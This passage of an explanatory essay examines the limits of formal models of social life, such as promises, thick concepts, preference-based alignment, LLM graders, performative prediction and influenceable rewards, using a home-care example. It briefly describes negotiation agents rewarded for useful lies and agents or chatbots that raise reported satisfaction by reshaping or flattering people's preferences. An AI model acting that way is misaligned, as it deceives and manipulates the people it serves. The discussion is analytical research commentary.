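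Yu and colleagues also note that a misleading claim in a negotiation can help secure a better outcome. Their reward for a remark rises with its contribution to the outcome, and the three dimensions they train on do not include social rules. They report that the trained model stayed safe in separate tests, but the reward does little to discourage useful lies.

### Whether a promise fits in a list of states

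Critics of formal models think that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of dimensions. The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as snow on a mountain, from institutional facts, which exist only because people accept certain rules. The rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Saying "I do" counts as marrying in a registry office but not on a stage. The argument from social meaning builds on this:

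1. What an act is, such as a promise, a gift or an insult, depends on shared rules and on the context.
2. A fixed list of states settles those rules in advance.
3. The people involved can contest the rules and change them.
4. So no fixed list of states is enough for social situations.

The missed promise supports the first premise. Suppose the worker told Ada, "I'll stay longer tomorrow and we'll read it together." On Searle's account, a promise puts the speaker under an obligation to do something the hearer wants. In a training exercise, the same words would create no obligation. If only coordinators may extend a visit, the worker may have promised time she had no authority to give. When she puts on her coat after twenty minutes the next day, she may be breaking her word, following instructions or both, but her movements are the same in every case.

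Formal models can still represent institutional facts if there are exact rules for recording them. Software keeps track of bank balances very well, for example, because banks have set such rules. The care agency could likewise announce that a promise counts only once a worker has logged it.

The second premise is about such a rule. If the state has a yes-or-no entry for an outstanding promise, somebody has to decide when to set it to "yes" and when to set it back. "I'll try to stay" might or might not count. If the daughter reads the letter to Ada over the phone, the promise may lapse, or Ada may still have wanted the company. They have to settle each case before it arises, and some of their answers will be bad. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use the familiar legal example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which, read literally, keeps out an ambulance. Their method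 lets the context lower the weight of a moral theory for a particular action. For example, a robot with little time to predict consequences would give less weight to a theory that depends on predicting them. This makes the rules more flexible, but a designer still has to specify which features of the context count.

However, the second premise fails if the state contains the conversation itself. A person or system reading a transcript of what the worker said still has to judge whether she made a promise.

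The complaint illustrates the third premise. Ada says the worker promised. The worker says she only hoped to have time. The daughter says reading a hospital letter is part of care, so nobody should have needed to promise it. All three may agree on everything that was said and done. They may settle the matter by talking, or the manager may forbid workers to promise time at all. A model can include some of these changes. A designer can list in advance that Ada may release the worker from her promise, because release is a normal part of promising, but a change in what counts as a promise is harder to list.

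A POMDP could treat "she promised" as a hidden variable with, say, a 60% chance of being true. This makes sense if the parties disagree about what the worker said, because a recording would settle it. It makes less sense if they disagree about which rule applies, because that question may have no answer until the people involved reach one. The salmonella, by contrast, was in the egg whether or not anyone had thought of it. The agent can forecast what the people will decide, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide for them.

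A defender can accept all three premises and still reply that designers can revise their states, just as agencies revise their forms. The rules of promising change slowly compared with a daily rota, and a program that only books visits may do well enough with one crude entry. The conclusion is therefore too strong, but the argument does support a narrower claim, that a list nobody can revise will eventually misdescribe some of what people do, and that people other than the designer are also entitled to say when it has.

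### Words that describe and judge

Some words are hard to turn into state variables because they describe and evaluate at once. "Cruel" is the standard example. Philosophers since Bernard Williams have called such concepts thick, and contrasted them with thin ones such as "good" or "preferable", which evaluate without describing much. If the agency wants its schedules never to be cruel, penalising distress would not reliably achieve this. Changing a dressing can hurt without being cruel, and a five-minute visit on the day after a husband's funeral may be cruel even if the widow hides what she feels.

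The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that one could separate a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and a condemnation. If so, a designer would need only the description. John McDowell doubted this in 1981, because the things people call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could state without understanding what is bad about them. In that case, no neutral description, however long, would tell a designer how to classify a new case.

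Language models complicate this dispute because they apply "cruel" to new cases much as people do, without having been given a description of what it covers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these models may approximate many thick concepts by learning how people use the words. If a language model counts as an outsider, this is some evidence against McDowell, though the model learned from text by people who do care about cruelty. It is little help to Hare's designer, who still can't write the description down.

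### Five ways to abstract too much

In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues named five "abstraction traps" that designers fall into when building machine-learning systems meant to be fair, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The examples here apply the traps to home care.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling too little of the system that has to be fair | Checking the bookings but not what workers do with them |
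| Portability | Reusing a tool where the norms differ | Moving the program to a town where a visitor should first sit down for tea |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the full meaning of a social concept | Defining fairness as equal minutes for every client |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool changes the practice around it | Missing that clients have stopped asking for slow tasks |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technology | Buying a better scheduler when the agency needs more staff |

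The formalism trap is close to the argument from social meaning. Equal minutes may seem fair to a manager and unfair to a client who takes ten of them to reach the door, and the two have to settle the disagreement by argument. Solutionism is a different kind of mistake because no improvement to the states or the reward would correct it. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to draw the boundary of the model to include people and institutions as well as software. This is sound advice for the framing trap, but designers can't learn from it, or from the list of traps, when to stop widening the model.

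### Preferences without reasons

Most work on aligning AI with human values represents those values as preferences, which describe them only thinly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy some combination of their preferences. They reject all four as general claims, partly because people can't always compare their values. They accept that learned rewards can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

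Their point about reasons is the most relevant here. Suppose a coordinator compares two schedules and prefers the one in which the worker reads Ada's letter with her. The coordinator may think that promises matter, or that hospital letters do. The next day, there is time for only one long visit. Ben has a hospital letter that nobody has promised to read, and another client has been promised a chat about football. Respect for promises favours the chat, while concern about hospital letters favours Ben. The recorded preference fits both reasons, so the program can't use it to choose between the two visits.

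More comparisons would help separate the two. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so whoever picks the useful ones must already have some idea of the values involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model the reasons directly, in three stages. A person judges the options by several concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They also want AI systems to follow standards that suit a social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

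In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 to measure how common the preference view is. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. They classed 66% as having a thin account of value and 3% as having a thick one.

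The figure for preferences partly reflects the sample. Smart and colleagues started from four widely cited papers on training models with human feedback, including "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", and looked only at work that cites them. The split between thin and thick is even less reliable. Pairs of readers agreed on it only 53% of the time, perhaps because "thick" is hard to apply by a written rule. The finding that most papers never define values is more reliable, since the readers agreed on it 75% of the time and it doesn't depend on any theory of value.

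### Roles, norms and richer models of value

In 2024 Joel Leibo and colleagues proposed a theory of appropriateness that starts from pattern completion rather than reward. On their account, people mostly act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and completing the pattern from experience. Communities maintain these patterns by approving of some conduct and punishing other conduct, even if only with a disapproving look. What is appropriate therefore varies with context, so an assistant that writes comedy should behave differently from one that handles complaints.

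This partly answers the third premise of the argument from social meaning. Appropriate behaviour changes as patterns of approval change, and an agent that keeps learning can follow. The theory also suggests better actions than those in the home-care model. A good care worker who is running late and has made a promise would phone ahead, apologise and arrange another time. But a community can approve of bad conduct. At an agency where everybody rushes, rushing is normal. Ada seldom complains, so her disapproval does little to change that. An agent trained only to fit in would learn to rush too, though this is no objection to the theory as a description of how norms work.

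Edelman and colleagues want a way of representing values that could support criticism of such a place. Their "thick models of value" should separate values from cravings, fads and outside pressure, represent shared norms and roles as well as individual wishes, and contain enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations. They compare these models to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. Someone who puts career before family makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure. A thick model is supposed to distinguish these cases, which a list of preferences can't do.

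They are equally critical of writing values down as plain text and leaving a language model to interpret it. Their example is a moderation system that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, because its guidelines don't capture who may use a word and why. Their alternative is "still mostly theoretical". It also needs a test for what counts as a value, and for this they appeal to what most people would recognise and what a person would endorse on reflection. Most people would recognise Ada's wish for company as a value. But if she wants the television on all day because she finds it company, her daughter may see that as just a habit, and a grammar of values won't resolve their disagreement.

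### Moving the rules into the grader

The argument from social meaning applies only partly to language models. Their state is text, so nobody has to decide in advance which remarks are promises. They have also learned many norms, including norms about how people argue over norms. But training them still requires a score, and the person or system that produces it has to judge whether the coordinator apologised or only said "sorry".

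Recent systems use another language model for grading. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every part, and GPT-5 scores each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. The total is that participant's reward. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on fixed rules. After each remark, its grader writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. In the complaint, one criterion might be "acknowledges the daughter's disappointment before explaining". The score for each quality is the share of its criteria that the remark passes. The trained models' goal achievement, as judged by language models, rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks.

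The detailed criteria are no longer fixed in advance, but the six qualities and the general order of priorities still are. Early remarks are rewarded most for building rapport, middle ones for advancing the goal, and late ones for closing on good terms. This training would encourage a coordinator to be warm to the daughter first and then press her to drop the complaint. If the real daughter objected, "That isn't an apology," the coordinator would have to answer her. A simulated daughter can raise the same objection in training, but it changes the coordinator's final score only if the grader agrees with her.

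The objection therefore now applies to the grader, and the gaps between graders' and people's scores suggest that it is still a serious one. Those gaps were measured with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and a current grader may agree with people much more closely. Some cases would still be unsettled, because people also disagree with each other. In the original SOTOPIA study, the human raters reached only moderate agreement, and Zhou and colleagues averaged their scores to get a standard for checking GPT-4's. Averaging is reasonable if the differences are mistakes, but if one rater thinks that "I'll try" is a promise and another doesn't, the average represents neither rater's view.

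Moving the rules to a grader still improves on a fixed list of states. An agency can rewrite a rubric in an afternoon, and it can have a grader that writes its own criteria output them. It could also have Ada, the worker and the daughter each mark the same draft reply. The rubric needs changing if all three disagree with the grader. If they disagree with one another, the agent should probably pass the complaint to a person.

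## Models that change the people they describe

Ada and her daughter can dispute a grader's verdict, but they may also adjust to it. Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather, but a forecast about people often reaches them, or someone who acts on it, and so changes the outcome it predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*, and give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it and thereby makes default more likely.

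Long before machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change the behaviour they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can respond to a published forecast in ways that make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts influence events and still come true.

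### A prediction that settles down

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with D(θ), the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back.

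The following example uses their formulas with invented details. The home-care agency predicts whether a client will start a conversation. At first, 70% of clients who live alone do so, and 30% of those who live with family. Then the care workers begin to see the predictions. They sit down when the figure is high and keep their coats on when it is low, which moves the true chance away from its starting value by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. For a client who lives alone,

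true chance = 70% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

The first model predicts that 70% of clients who live alone will start a conversation, and 74% do. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% do. The figures settle at 75% for this group and, by the same process, at 25% for clients who live with family. The predictions are then exactly right, so a manager would see no reason to change the model. But clients who live with family now start fewer conversations than before, only because the workers expect less of them.

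A model that exaggerated the difference between the two groups would have a smaller error than the stable model. If it predicted 83% and 17%, the true figures would be 77% and 23%, and its average squared error would be about 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. Its predictions would push the groups further apart, making them easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, relates this to power. Any firm can try to predict people better, but a firm with enough reach can also profit by steering them.

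Retraining converges quickly if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may never converge, or may converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly people react to them. Predictions are calibrated when the predicted chances match the observed frequencies. He also proves that such predictions can be the worst available. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a worker will read a client's letters aloud. The worker always reads them if the prediction is above 50%, never does if it is below, and tosses a coin at exactly 50%. Predicting 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and stable, yet any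 other prediction would have a smaller error. Predicting 100% for everyone would be exactly right, and so would predicting 0%. These two predictions are equally accurate, even though the first leads to every client's letters being read aloud and the second to none being read.

### Accurate predictions and worse care

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

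Suppose, using invented numbers, that equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours. Among patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast tumours, 50% survive six months with it and 30% without it. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months. Yet the model becomes better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors, and its AUC, a standard measure of this, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half.

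The reverse happens when doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and give them a drug that works. Fewer of them then have heart attacks than the model predicted, so a fall in its accuracy can be a sign that the treatment succeeded. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it was useless for their decisions, because it changed nothing. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes under the old and new policies as well as monitor the model's accuracy.

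### When people's wishes change

Everyone in the cancer example agrees that survival is good. It is harder to judge a policy that changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP to cover this case. Its dynamic-reward MDP is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ), where θ is a person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and Θ is the set of such states. The transition function T gives the joint probability of the next s and θ, so the agent's actions can change both. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on which cognitive state θ is used to evaluate the transition.

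Suppose a client rates each month of home care out of ten:

| | Long visits | Short visits |
|---|---|---|
| While she expects conversation | 8 | 4 |
| Once she has stopped expecting it | 7 | 9 |

A month of short visits moves her to the second row, where she finds a longer stay slightly intrusive. A month of long visits moves her back. If she starts in the first row, a year of long visits scores 12 × 8 = 96. A year of short visits scores 4 in the first month and 9 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 103. An agent that maximises her reported satisfaction will therefore choose short visits, even if the worker's time costs nothing.

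Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what such an agent should maximise. The third column of the table applies each standard to this client, using the agency's old rota of long visits as the baseline without the agent.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Favours | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The client's, month by month | Short | Rewards making her easier to please |
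| Final reward | The client's at the end of the year | Short | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The client's at the start | Long | Holds her to wishes she may outgrow |
| Natural shifts | That of the person she would have become without the agent | Long | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | The client's each month, but the agent may not affect how her wishes develop | Long | May allow little except inaction |
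| Myopic | The client's this month, ignoring later months | Long | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | That of whichever version the designer considers right | Either | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version she could become; none may do worse than without the agent | Long | May allow only inaction |

Most of the standards seem to protect her, but that depends on when the agency installs the agent. If it does so after a year of short visits, and those visits become the baseline, every standard except the privileged one favours short visits. ParetoUD, the most cautious standard, then rules out even one month of long visits, because the client who has stopped expecting conversation would rate that month 7 instead of 9.

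The initial-reward standard can also push people away from their initial wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial wishes will persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans helps in some cases and makes others worse. In the home-care example, the real-time standard favours short visits only if the agent plans more than five months ahead, because the first month's low rating takes that long to recover. But an agent that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

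Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already use some of these standards, although nobody deliberately chose them. Training recommender systems by reinforcement learning resembles using the real-time standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training chatbots on human feedback resembles using the final standard, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

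Adding θ to the state would let an agent predict how the client will change, but it wouldn't determine which version of her ratings the agent should use. The ratings themselves don't determine this either. Suppose "long" now means that the worker cooks breakfast, and "short" means that she helps the client cook it. A client who expects someone to cook for her rates these 8 and 4, and after a month's practice she rates them 7 and 9. The mathematics is the same as before, but most people would call this change an improvement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal model alone.

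A richer model might still separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's rewards apply to the change itself, so that the model could record that the client wanted to learn to cook but never wanted to stop expecting company. This would help if she has a settled view of how she wants to change, but not if that view also changes over time.

### Evidence from social media feeds

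Social media companies rank posts by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. To test how this affects users, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

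The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the latest ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings normally vary.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
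| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what they had said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore a different target from clicks, but not an obviously neutral one. The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed permanently.

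Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for longer-lasting change. In the summer of 2023, they paid users of X (formerly Twitter) to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

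The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Testing a system by removing it can therefore miss effects that persist. An agency that brought back long visits for two months and saw no change in its clients might wrongly conclude that short visits had never affected them.

Other experiments changed the algorithm instead of switching it off. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 on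 Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't measurably change. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment in which a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

These effects are small, and an individual user would hardly notice them, but they establish that the choice of ranking can change people's attitudes as well as what they see. Stray and colleagues also found that users became a little less hostile while liking their feeds a little less, which illustrates the problem with judging a ranking by user satisfaction.

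### Work that fits the log

Institutions can change people without a learning algorithm. Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) describes one way this happens, which he calls capture. An organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can follow it in real time. Agre contrasts this with surveillance, such as a camera recording what people are doing anyway.

Suppose the home-care agency gives its workers an app with buttons for "arrived", "medication given", "breakfast made" and "left". A worker who used to chat while the porridge cooked now has to finish one task before starting the next, and there is no button for conversation. Managers train new staff from the list of buttons. After a year the log is an almost perfect record of the visits, because workers now do little besides the tasks that have buttons. Checking the log against observed visits would find few errors. To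 see what had been lost, the agency would have to compare these visits with those from before the app.

Unlike capture, which changes what people do, C. Thi Nguyen's "value capture" changes what they care about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a story about a relative of his who went on a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, and they turned down the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough steps. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than the holiday.

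Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because clear numbers are easier to reason with and to use when justifying decisions to others. A coordinator can defend "twelve visits" in a meeting more easily than "Ada seemed happier". Nguyen considers this harmful because people stop adjusting their values in the light of their own experience and adopt a measure that an institution usually designed for its own purposes, such as managing staff.

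When an agent optimises an incomplete proxy but the person's values stay fixed, she can see that she is losing something. If the coordinator instead comes to care only about completed visits, her aims match the agent's reward exactly. She would see nothing wrong with the reward, so asking her to review it would not bring conversation back into it.

### Telling harm from welcome change

Agencies still have reason to measure care, because an agency without records can neglect people more easily. If nobody logs arrival times, Ada's daughter can't show that her mother's half-hour visits last only twenty minutes. The clients who get the worst care may also be the least able to complain, but a table of visit lengths by client would reveal them. The daughter can also dispute the measure, just as a manager can dispute the weights in an explicit model. She could argue, for example, that the agency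 should count only visits of at least thirty minutes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a group of patients has had poor treatment in the past, an accurate model will predict poor results for them. A hospital could take that prediction as a reason to withhold treatment or to find out what had gone wrong.

Measures can also change people for the better. Someone who starts walking because of a step counter and comes to enjoy it has benefited from adopting a crude measure for a while. Nguyen's objection applies if she can no longer ask whether the measure is still useful to her.

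Suppose satisfaction at the agency has risen after months of short visits. The agency can't tell from the scores alone whether the visits improved or the clients gave up on conversation. It could ask new clients to rate the same kind of visit. If they give it 4 and long-standing clients give it 9, the long-standing clients have probably changed more than the visits have. The agency would also have to follow the same people over time, because those who hated short visits may have left. It could also track outcomes that don't depend on expectations, such as missed medication, weight loss, or how often a client speaks to anybody in a week. If these get worse while satisfaction rises, the change is probably harmful.

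If they stay the same, the agency needs to know what clients think of the change itself. It could ask them at the start how they would feel about coming to expect less company, and ask again later. The client who learned to cook would probably approve both times. Where the answers conflict, the agency could give a randomly chosen group long visits for a few months and then let each person choose. The long visits would influence that choice too, and the experiment on X suggests that some effects of the short ones might not wear off. But if a client has recently had both kinds of visit, knows she can change her mind, and chooses the short one, her choice is a much better reason to book it than a 9 on a survey.
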